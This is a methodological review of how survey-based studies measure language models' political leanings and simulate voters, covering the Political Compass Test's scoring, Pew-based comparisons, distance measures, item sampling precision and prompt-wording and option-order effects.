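# How far survey findings about the political attitudes of language models generalise

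## What these studies ask and what they try to infer

Since 2022, researchers have given language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, existing political questionnaires written for people. They ask a model dozens or hundreds of questions, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, and record each answer. Some researchers use the answers to infer the model's own political leaning. Others tell the model to answer as a person of a given age, state and party, repeat this for many such people, and treat the results as an estimate of public opinion.

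An item is one survey question or statement with its answer options, and an instrument is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. The published conclusion nearly always covers more than the researchers tested. For example, "chatbots lean left" applies to every phrasing, user and topic, but the study behind it may have used only one phrasing and no users.

### From probabilities to answers

A language model takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens can be words or parts of words. If the prompt is a survey item with options lettered A to D, the model assigns some probability to each letter and some to other tokens, such as the first word of a refusal.

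*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, describes two ways of generating text from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word. The other method draws a word at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one.

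Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 to the letters A, B, C and D. At a temperature of 1, it will answer D in about four out of ten runs, where a run is one independent answer to the same prompt with the same settings. D's share rises to 53% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 33% at a temperature of 2. Under greedy decoding the model always answers D, so a researcher who looks only at that answer cannot tell this model from one that gives D a probability of 99%.

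Researchers can also read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the probability of each option letter, ignored all other continuations and rescaled the letter probabilities to sum to 1. If the letters had 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, with the remaining 0.20 on other words, rescaling would give the 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 above, and the result would not show how much probability had been on other words.

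Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which in principle should always produce the same one. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of models as explainers of party positions, reports that repeated draws of the same verdict disagreed on 1.3% to 9.2% of items, depending on the model, which is in line with what others have seen at a temperature of zero. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. When *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to imitate Republican readers, the interface did not accept a temperature setting.

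### The model as respondent and the model as stand-in

Many early studies of language models as survey respondents used the Political Compass Test, a public online questionnaire. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic and a social axis. According to a reconstruction of the scoring in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), only 18 of the 62 items affect the economic position.

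Röttger and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2024 and found 12 studies that had given the test to a language model. The earliest, by Hartmann and colleagues in January 2023, put ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Ten used a forced choice, meaning a prompt designed to make the model pick one listed option. Eight did not report their generation settings, and six of those eight very likely asked each question once at a temperature above zero and so reported a single random sample of the model's answers. The test is still in use. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) administers all 62 items in several languages. According to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), most measurements of political stance still adapt surveys written for humans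 and treat the forced choice as the model's position.

Santurkar and colleagues also treated models as survey respondents, but compared their answers with people's instead of using a scoring key. They took 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and compared the answer probabilities of nine models with the recorded answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. This shows how closely a model matches particular groups, which is more specific than its position on a political map. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model tuned on human feedback, scored 0.721 against liberals and 0.661 against the very conservative. The company's small untuned model, ada, matched the very conservative slightly better, scoring 0.811 against them and 0.798 against liberals. The tuned model also typically put more than 99%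 of its probability on one option, while no sizeable group of people is that united on a contested question.

The stand-in design is slightly older. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to simulate respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent they wrote a short first-person backstory giving race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and other traits. They measured the probability that the model would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with one candidate or the other. Each backstory is a persona, and the collected answers of many personas are a simulated sample, which Argyle and colleagues call a silicon sample. Averaged over all the personas, the simulated Republican share of the two-party vote was 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the real respondents.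 It was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020.

It is tempting to read across from one design to the other: the model leans left, therefore its simulated voters will too, or the simulated voters look right, therefore the model is balanced. Neither follows, and the reason is visible in the formula that Argyle and colleagues start from. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall vote is then

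P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

summed over all backstories. A model with no persona in its prompt behaves, on this account, as if it supplied its own mixture of backstories, P(B), which reflects who writes on the internet. A simulated sample throws that mixture away and takes P(B) from a real survey. All it needs from the model is P(V | B), the answer given the person.

A model's default answers can misrepresent a country even if the model simulates its parties accurately. Suppose half a country's people are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans favour a policy, so that 55% of the country supports it. Model X reproduces both party shares exactly when told which party to answer for. Without a persona, its answers favour the policy 76% of the time, as if four in five respondents were Democrats. Model Y's answers favour it 55% of the time whatever the prompt.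 An audit of default answers would rate X as biased and Y as perfectly representative, although X simulates the parties perfectly and Y is useless for that purpose.

In practice, a model's default lean can also affect its answers under a persona. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found a centre-left lean in its predictions of how individual members would vote. But the effect varies, so it can't be measured in one design and subtracted in the other. GPT-3's simulated electorate was too Democratic in 2012 and 2016 and too Republican in 2020. Santurkar and colleagues measured how well models matched a group by default, which they called "representativeness", and how well they matched it under a persona, which they called "steerability". Personas brought most models somewhat closer to the group in question, but models that had matched some groups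 better than others still did.

The reverse inference, from default answers to a population, looks even weaker. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label in the prompt and 0.52 with one. Even when the averages match well, simulated people may not combine opinions the way real people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among personas as among humans.

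A simulated sample can be checked against a survey of the people it is meant to represent, but there is no correct answer against which to check a measurement of a model's own lean. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow tests from economists who ask people to value things that have no market price. These tests check whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated, whether different question formats agree, and whether answers change with the things that should affect them. They gave six models a survey about paying for cleaner water and had each model answer as an adviser to a household, so that recommending less money for strictly more clean water would count as a mistake rather than a preference. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, voted yes in all 600 first-round draws, including at $3,000 a year, but when asked for the most the household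 should pay, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. Alexander and Kling note that passing such tests shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

### One item, from question to claim

In February 2021 Pew asked Americans whether they would support or oppose limiting the number of Chinese students in the United States. The options were "strongly support", "somewhat support", "somewhat oppose" and "strongly oppose". Santurkar and colleagues used this poll and 14 others, and their procedure is fairly typical of how these studies use a survey question.

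Researchers first choose a question, from Pew's surveys or elsewhere, and settle its wording. Pew asks its questions in sequence, but a model usually sees each one alone, so Santurkar and colleagues rewrote questions that referred back to earlier ones. Researchers also label the options with letters and fix their order, which here is Pew's own. They decide whether the model should answer with a letter alone, a letter after some reasoning, or free text that someone must classify later. They also decide whether the prompt includes a persona and what it reveals about the person asking, which is commonly nothing. A configuration is one complete set of these choices, together with the language and the decoding settings. The number of runs is a separate choice.

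Researchers then choose which people to compare the model with. In an invented example, the answer probabilities, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for the model, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30 for Democrats, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for Republicans. The model looks closer to the Democrats, though how much closer depends on the measure used.

Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the probability moved times the distance it moves. When neighbouring options are one step apart, this equals the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions' running totals. After the first, second and third options, the model's totals are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and the Democrats' are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70. The distance is therefore 0.10, which corresponds to moving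 a tenth of the answers by one step. The Republicans' totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, so the gaps are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the distance is 1.00. The largest possible distance on N options is N − 1, so dividing by 3 for these four options puts the results between 0 and 1, at 0.033 for Democrats and 0.333 for Republicans.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the distributions option by option. For a model distribution p and a human distribution q it is

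KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

with k running over the options. It is zero when the two are identical, it generally changes if p and q trade places, and it becomes infinite if the model uses an option that no human chose. It also takes no account of order. Santurkar and colleagues give the case in which every person answers "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that always says "not at all" is as wrong as it can be, but the divergence cannot separate them. Their normalised Wasserstein distance can, though only by assuming that all steps are equal, so that moving from "somewhat support" to "somewhat oppose" counts the same as moving from "somewhat" to "strongly".

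Mean squared difference is the simplest of the three. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) rescales answers to a 0-to-1 scale, squares the difference between the model's score and the human average on each item, and averages the results. In the example, the mean positions are 0.667 for the model, 0.633 for Democrats and 0.333 for Republicans.

| Measure | Model to Democrats | Model to Republicans | Ratio |
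|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance, divided by 3 | 0.033 | 0.333 | 10 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.029 | 0.456 | 16 |
| Squared difference of means | 0.001 | 0.111 | 100 |

All three measures agree on the direction here, but they can disagree. A public split evenly between the two extreme options has the same mean as one split evenly between the two middle options, so the squared difference between the means is zero while the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.333. Libovický found a disagreement when comparing Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with US answers to the World Values Survey. When the model gave bare scores, switching from greedy decoding to sampling brought it closer to Americans by mean squared difference (0.098 to 0.073) but took it further away by Kullback-Leibler divergence (1.71 to 2.99).

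The form of the answer also affects the distance. Under greedy decoding, the model in the example always answers "strongly oppose", and its normalised Wasserstein distances become 0.367 from Democrats and 0.667 from Republicans. It is still 0.300 closer to Democrats, but although it previously looked almost indistinguishable from them, it is now further from them than it was from Republicans before.

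The last step is to combine many items into an overall result. Santurkar and colleagues subtract each normalised distance from 1 and average the results. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, also count the items on which the model is closer to Democrats, treating a lead of 0.300 the same as a lead of 0.001. For six recent models, the share of such items was 57% to 63% across 1,540 Pew items, and 75% to 82% across the 293 items with a partisan gap above 0.2, where Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents differ most. Either range could support the statement "all six models lean left", but the two would give readers rather different impressions of the models.

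### What a study observes and what it claims

At each step above, the researchers tried one or a few of many possible values. The table compares what Santurkar and colleagues observed with what a claim like "language models lean left" would need to cover. They limit their own conclusions to the United States and leave open whether multiple-choice results carry over to ordinary conversation.

| Choice | Observed | Also inside the general claim |
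|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,498 questions from Pew polls of 2017–2021 | Later issues, and issues Pew did not poll |
| Wording and order | Pew's, lightly edited, with checks on other templates and orders | Any phrasing a user might choose |
| Form of answer | Probabilities of option letters | Essays, advice, conversation |
| Apparent asker | None stated | Users who reveal their politics |
| Population | US adults and 60 groups among them | Publics elsewhere |
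| Runs | Probabilities read directly | Sampled answers, on other days and after updates |
| Models | Nine, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs | Everything released since |

A large number in one row does not make up for a small number in another. A study with 1,500 items in a single wording provides plenty of evidence about items but only one observation about wording, even if each prompt is repeated a hundred times. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under the usual prompt is real, but argue that a single-prompt audit reveals little about how a model will behave in use. Röttger and colleagues conclude that researchers should make "local rather than global claims", tied to a particular application and backed by robustness tests.

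Studies that use models to simulate human samples can also generalise beyond what they tested. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers commonly check a model against human data in some settings, then rely on it in others where no human data exist. The second setting may be a small variation on the first, such as a game with more rounds, or it may be far broader. The developers of one model, Centaur, say it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language. The type of check also matters. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a researcher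 with only the simulated data could hardly have told a real effect from an absent one.

Building a simulated sample involves, if anything, more choices than auditing a model's political lean, because the researcher must also choose the content and format of the personas. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared many configurations against the same human data and found that some agreed with it more closely than two halves of the human sample agreed with each other. The ones that did so most often gave the model little or no demographic information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the personas produced the agreement.

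## Choosing the topics and items

Most researchers take their political questions from public tests, opinion polls or questionnaires for voters instead of writing their own. These sources were not designed to test language models. The choice of questions determines which disputes a result covers and, often, how far left a model appears.

### Where the items come from

A ready-made test such as the Political Compass Test comes with a scoring rule, so a researcher can assign a model a political position without any data on people. But the researcher must then accept the test makers' decisions about what counts as left or right. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that the makers have published little about how they developed and pretested the test's propositions. They add that some propositions are loaded and others irrelevant, such as "Astrology accurately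 explains many things." The test dates from 2001 and has hardly changed since, so it misses newer disputes and keeps some that are no longer as contentious.

Opinion polls include real people's answers, which can replace a scoring key. Törnberg and Schimmel extracted 1,556 items from 15 Pew polls of 2017 to 2021 and found usable answers from Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents for 1,540 of them. Items drawn from polls leave out anything the pollsters didn't ask about and any issue that has emerged since. The human answers also become outdated, so a model released in 2025 is compared with partisans' views from several years earlier.

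Voting-advice questionnaires are a third source. Before an election, voters answer policy questions on a website, which shows them which parties or candidates gave similar answers. Since the parties have answered the same questions, researchers don't have to decide which answer is left-wing. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collected 239 such statements from seven European countries. Each statement concerns a concrete policy, but one that mattered in a particular country at a particular election.

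They could also make a model that tends to agree with statements look left-wing. Ceron and colleagues simulated a respondent that agrees with every statement and found that it matched left and centre parties more often than right-wing ones, because right-wing parties disagree more often. To guard against this, they analysed the models' agreements and disagreements separately, and the larger models were closest to left-wing parties in both.

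Other researchers pick a few contested issues. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) scores models on highly polarised topics. It sorts answers into pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral, subtracts the pro-Republican share from the pro-Democratic share, and then penalises inconsistent answers. This gives a sharp partisan contrast, but it doesn't cover how models handle issues without a clear ideological divide, a limitation stated in the paper.

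All these sources reflect what pollsters, parties or test makers consider important. Röttger and a different group of colleagues based IssueBench on what people ask chatbots. According to *MillStone* (2025), they took issues and prompt templates from collections of real chats and generated 2.49 million open-ended prompts for eight models. Such a set will contain few prompts on issues that voters care about but rarely raise with a chatbot.

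### What the Political Compass Test counts

The scoring rule of the Political Compass Test is secret. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues recovered it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the public website and recording the two coordinates it returned for each. They then fitted a linear model, in which each answer to each item adds a fixed amount to a coordinate. On 50 sets of answers held out of the fitting, the typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to 10, so the reconstruction is close to exact.

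Besides the 18 items that count towards the economic axis, 43 count towards the social axis, and no item counts towards both. The remaining item, the proposition that a genuine free market requires limits on the power of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies, affects neither score. Debevc and colleagues tried all four options for it on the website, and the coordinates did not change.

Törnberg and Schimmel, who coded the items by reading them, had classed the proposition on monopolies as left-wing and economic. They had also set aside six others as non-political, including the ones about astrology and about some people being naturally unlucky. Yet the answer on monopolies doesn't affect the political score, while switching between the extreme options on any other item, including the one on astrology, changes it by at least 0.36 points.

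Economic items also carry more weight than social ones. Switching from one extreme option to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for each of the 18 economic items, and the social coordinate by 0.47 for each of the 43 social items. Both axes are about 20 points wide. Reversing two economic answers can therefore move a model by about 2.2 points. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the economic positions of the five models in English were within 1.4 points of one another, so changing two answers could be enough to move the last model to first place.

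A model that gives the same answer to every item gets an economic score of zero, because agreeing is the right-wing answer on nine of the 18 economic items and the left-wing answer on the other nine. The social items split 31 to 12, so 19 of them are not cancelled out. At a little under a quarter of a point each, these move the social score more than four points from zero. Debevc and colleagues report a social score of about +4.36 for a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", and they interpret the positive score as authoritarian. The size matches this calculation, but the direction is less certain. Törnberg and Schimmel coded agreement as the right-wing answer on 25 of the 35 social items they classed as political, so constant disagreement should look libertarian.

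A milder tendency to agree has a similar effect. Törnberg and Schimmel coded 36 of the 62 items as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. They estimate that the 16 extra right-wing items would move a model that habitually agrees to the right by about 0.26 on a normalised scale (16 divided by 62). The models in their study still scored on the left.

Random answers average out at the centre of the map, where they can be mistaken for moderate views. A single random completion of the test will still miss the centre by some distance. From the variances that Debevc and colleagues give, the standard deviation is about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. Averaging over many prompts, as they did with 300 configurations, removes most of this scatter, so a model that answers at random looks consistently centrist.

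Individual answers can show that a model scoring near the centre is not answering as a moderate would. Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model from Google, scored near the centre although it favoured a "strongly" option on almost four items in five. Only half of its answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction, as chance would produce. The much larger Gemma 3 27B, when told to answer as a centrist, favoured a "strongly" option on only 21% of economic and 26% of social items, but 64% of its economic answers and 71% of its social answers still pointed left or libertarian. A study that reports a position near the centre should therefore also report how many answers were strong and how many pointed each way. Even then, the centre is only the zero point of a scoring rule and need not match any public's average opinion.

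### How the choice of items moves the headline

The audit of six models by Törnberg and Schimmel is the cleanest example, because the models, the prompt and the measure stay the same while the set of items changes. (The prompt said nothing about who was asking, which matters a good deal on these very items.)

| Pew items | Number | Items on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| All with partisan benchmarks | 1,540 | 57–63% |
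| The 500 with the largest partisan gaps | 500 | 70–77% |
| Partisan gap above 0.2 | 293 | 75–82% |

If a model is closer to Democrats on 60% of all the items and on 78% of the 293 most partisan ones, it is closer to them on only about 56% of the other 1,247. Democrats and Republicans give nearly the same answers to many of those, so a small difference decides which party counts as closer, even if the model is far from both.

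The partisan gap comes only from the human answers, so choosing items by it isn't cherry-picking. But the figure for the 293 items chosen this way describes how models answer questions on which the parties disagree, whereas the figure for all 1,540 describes how they answer the kind of question Pew asks, including many that hardly divide the parties.

Switching instruments can change which model looks more biased. Faulborn and colleagues tested 11 models, now several generations old, on the Political Compass Test and on political items from the World Values Survey. The Compass exaggerated the left lean of GPT-3.5 in particular. The two instruments ordered about 11 of the 55 pairs of models differently on cultural questions (Kendall's τ = 0.6) and about 8 on economic questions (τ = 0.71). Faulborn and colleagues don't think this discredits earlier work with the Compass. The direction of the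 lean has so far been more consistent across instruments than its size or the ranking of models, and the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left on all three of their instruments.

Even the direction of a model's political lean may not carry over from questionnaires to concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested models on Smartvote, the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and on 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026. In the main comparison, the models read the summary of each referendum from the government's official booklet and voted yes or no. Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and correlated their rank with how often each model agreed with them. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from left to right. The average across eight leading models was −0.77 on Smartvote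 and +0.34 on the referenda. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more often than with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points less often on the referenda.

These results don't establish that the models are centrists. Some of the change comes from the answer format, since Smartvote has four options and a referendum has two. Two models also voted no on almost everything. One of them, xAI's Grok 4.20, supported only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. The referenda had also already taken place, and GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 47 of 48, so it may have been recalling the results rather than judging the proposals. Still, a model's position on Smartvote did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda, although with eight models only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

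Smaller decisions also matter. Barmettler dropped eight Smartvote questions that ask respondents to divide up a budget, because their format didn't suit the analysis. Barmettler notes that this removed some of the fiscal questions on which left and right often differ most.

### Results by topic

An overall score also hides differences between topics. Ceron and colleagues sorted their statements into eight policy areas and looked only at those on which a model kept the same stance under several rewordings. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, favoured environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, which fits the usual finding of a left lean. But they also favoured law and order, and they took no clear side on migration. The same models would therefore have looked left-wing in a survey only about welfare and the environment, but conservative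 in one only about crime.

More recent work also finds that results depend on the topic. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that IssueBench, which uses realistic requests for writing help, found persistent biases that vary by issue. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares 14 topics across 11 models and 16 languages. Topic alone accounts for 26% of the systematic variation in its main measure of political position, while all effects involving the model account for 12%. Most of the rest involves language, mainly because changing the language shifts positions on different topics in different directions. The paper concludes that audits need to report each topic separately. It also tested whether models treat the two sides of an issue alike, and found much the same pattern across topics from model to model. If that holds generally, adding models to a study won't make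 up for having too few topics.

When researchers combine topics into one score, topics with more items implicitly count for more. Suppose a model is closer to Democrats on 80% of 200 environmental items and on 40% of 50 items about crime. Weighting every item equally gives 72%, while weighting the two topics equally gives 60%. Neither figure is wrong, but the first depends on how many questions the pollster happened to ask about each topic.

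This is the main problem with studies that rest on two or three issues, as some simulations of voters do. If a model sides with Democrats on 60% of all political issues and a researcher draws three at random, there is a 35% chance that the model sides with Republicans on at least two of them and the study reports the opposite lean. Researchers also seldom draw issues at random. They tend to pick famous controversies, where Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest the lean is likely to be larger than usual.

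A narrow set of items is adequate, however, when the claim is equally narrow. A researcher who wants to know how chatbots answer questions about abortion needs items about abortion, and 30 good ones will be more useful than 1,500 on other topics. This also follows Röttger and colleagues' advice to make local claims. Even a narrow claim needs more than one item per issue, though. Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work "should not expect society's support", and also that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. A person could hold both views, but a study with only one of these items would have put the model on the right on welfare if it used the first and on the left if it used the second.

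### How precise a given number of items is

If the items are a random sample of independent questions, the usual formula gives the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's result and the result for all the questions it stands for. For a share p over n items it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a share of 0.60, the standard error is 0.28 with 3 items, 0.062 with 62 and 0.012 with 1,540. Adding and subtracting two standard errors gives a rough 95% interval. With 62 items, the number in the Political Compass Test, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.72 and so includes an even split. With 1,540 it runs from about 0.58 to 0.62. With 3 items the upper limit is above 1, which is impossible for a share and suggests that 3 items are too few for this formula. For an average score instead of a share, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root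 of the number of items.

Items on the same topic are not independent, though. A model that favours one limit on carbon emissions will probably favour the next, so the second item adds less information than the first. Let m be the number of items per topic and ρ the correlation between the results on two items from the same topic. Each item then shares part of its variation with m − 1 others, and the variance of the average grows by the factor

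1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and use it when they interview several people from the same neighbourhood. With 10 items per topic and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 62 such items give about as much information as 62 / 2.8 ≈ 22 independent ones.

| Items | SE if independent | Equivalent independent items | SE with 10 items per topic, ρ = 0.2 |
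|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.062 | 22 | 0.104 |
| 293 | 0.029 | 105 | 0.048 |
| 1,540 | 0.012 | 550 | 0.021 |

If answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, a model whose true share is 0.60 has about a 17% chance of scoring below one half on 62 items, compared with about 5% if the items were independent. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and researchers should estimate the correlation from their own results. A simple way to allow for clustering without estimating the correlation is to resample whole topics instead of single items, but this works poorly with only a few topics.

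Adding more items on the same topics soon stops helping. If items on the same topic have a correlation of ρ, a survey with k topics is equivalent to at most k/ρ independent items, however many items it has on each topic. With six topics and a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 30 independent items, so a researcher who can add more items should usually write them on new topics.

Comparisons between models need fewer items, provided that all the models answer the same ones. Suppose one model is closer to Democrats on 37 of 62 items, and another on those 37 plus four more. If we treat their answers as two separate samples, the difference of 0.065 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.087. But the models differ on only four items, so the standard error calculated from the item-by-item differences is 0.031, before any correction for clustering.

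### When the items are a sample and when they are the target

All of these formulas assume that the items represent a larger set of questions, which isn't always true. Suppose Swiss voters ask a chatbot to fill in Smartvote for them, and an election authority wants to know which parties the answers favour. There are no questions to generalise to beyond Smartvote's 75, so the standard error over items is zero, and the only uncertainty comes from repeated runs and from the configurations that voters might use. But if the authority wants to say that the chatbot leans left on Swiss politics in general, the 75 questions are a sample, and the result should include the standard error over items.

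The Political Compass Test is a fixed list of items, but researchers nearly always use it to draw broader conclusions. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri resampled the test's items with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated each result. They treat the resulting intervals as a measure of how much a result depends on the particular items in the test, rather than as ordinary sampling error. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 2.1 points further to the right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.5. The direction of the difference stayed the same in most of the resampled lists, but its size varied widely. Across the five models, five of the 18 economic items produced 57% of the total movement between the two languages.

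Even a study that treats its items as a sample has to stretch sampling theory, because no list of all political questions exists from which to draw at random. The standard error then estimates roughly how much the result would change if the same people had written another batch of questions in the same way, but not how much it would change with another kind of question. With 67 Smartvote questions and 48 referenda, the largest possible standard errors for a share, before accounting for clustering, are 6 and 7 percentage points. Yet in Barmettler's study, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points between the two, several times more than those errors would suggest, though part of the fall may have come from the change in answer options. A researcher making a claim about political leaning in general therefore needs at least two instruments of different kinds, and should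 report the result for each before averaging them.

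## Wording, option order and answer labels

The wording of a survey question and the order and labels of its options affect people's answers. They also affect models' answers, often in different ways, so a study that uses only one version of each question can't separate the effect of that version from the model's politics.

### How the same question gets a different answer

A language model computes its answer probabilities from the whole prompt, so any edit can change them. An edit is more likely to change the answer itself when the options had similar probabilities. Suppose a rewording adds 0.3 to the log-odds of "agree" (the natural logarithm of the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing). A 48% probability of agreeing rises to 55%, so under greedy decoding the answer changes from "disagree" to "agree". A 95% probability rises only to 96%, and the answer stays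 the same.

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered "no" to the statement "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures". It answered "yes" when the statement said that a person who had committed no crime need not be anxious about such measures. Being anxious is not quite the same as being afraid, but the difference hardly justifies the opposite answer.

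Other edits don't change the question itself. Reversing the options changes each answer's position and usually its letter. Replacing letters with numbers changes the tokens the model chooses between, and some tokens are more probable than others whatever they stand for. A different instruction, such as "respond to the statement" instead of "give your opinion", can suggest a different kind of reply. Negating a statement is different because it should reverse the answer, so a model that agrees with both the statement and its negation has contradicted itself.

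In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of prompt edit separately on models from four open families, at a temperature of zero. They took opinion items from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a collection of questions about values, and used three sets of factual questions for comparison. They measured consistency as the share of an item's versions that produced its most common answer.

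| What changed | Opinion items | Factual items |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Layout of the prompt | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Labels of options | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.94 |

How the prompt presented the answers mattered more than how it was worded, and opinion items were less stable than factual ones throughout. The figure of 0.33 needs careful interpretation. Consistency can't fall below 0.25 on an item with four options, and a perfectly predictable model that always picked the first option would score 0.25 if each answer came first equally often. Kamal and colleagues also say they tracked the correct answer through each reordering, but opinion items have no correct answer. If they compared any of the opinion responses by letter instead of by content, the figure is too low.

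### Random scatter and systematic pull

Low consistency can come from random instability or systematic bias. A randomly unstable model changes its answers in no particular direction when a researcher repeats or rewords the question, so averaging over more runs and wordings cancels the changes out. A systematically biased model favours a certain label or position, so its answers shift towards whichever option the researcher gives that label or position. Averaging a thousand runs with the same option order will give a result that looks very precise but still contains the bias.

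Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, were among the first to measure such a pull on a large scale. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to ask people about things like their sex, income and health insurance. They read the answer probabilities, kept the letters in alphabetical order and moved the answers through every possible arrangement (or a large sample of them). On a question with k options, a model that responds only to the content will then choose the letter A with an average probability of 1/k. They defined A-bias as the departure from that:

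A-bias = P(A) − 1/k.

All the models had a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training models to follow instructions did not remove it. In this design the letter A always comes first, so the measure combines bias towards the letter with bias towards the first position. But the bias persisted when the letter A appeared in other positions, so the letter itself was at least part of the cause.

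Newer work found a bias in the opposite direction. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine models. They ran the original and altered versions 25 times each, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. When they reversed the options, so that the first one came last, all nine models chose it more often. The increase was between 5% and 189% for eight of them, while Llama 3.1 8B chose it about 21 times as often. In their printed example, each number moves with its answer, so "1=Very important" ends up at the bottom of the list. This suggests that the cause is position rather than label. However, in the text they describe the numbers as staying in place, in which case the answer's label would change along with its position and either could be the cause.

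These results may not conflict, since the models, labels and ways of reading the answer all differed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on moral dilemmas and found that the direction of the order bias varied even within one experiment. When the options were "yes" and "no", Google's models favoured the option printed first, while Anthropic's Claude models, where their bias was sizeable, favoured the last. With other labels, the same model could favour the opposite position. Researchers therefore have to measure the bias for each model and format rather than apply a standard correction.

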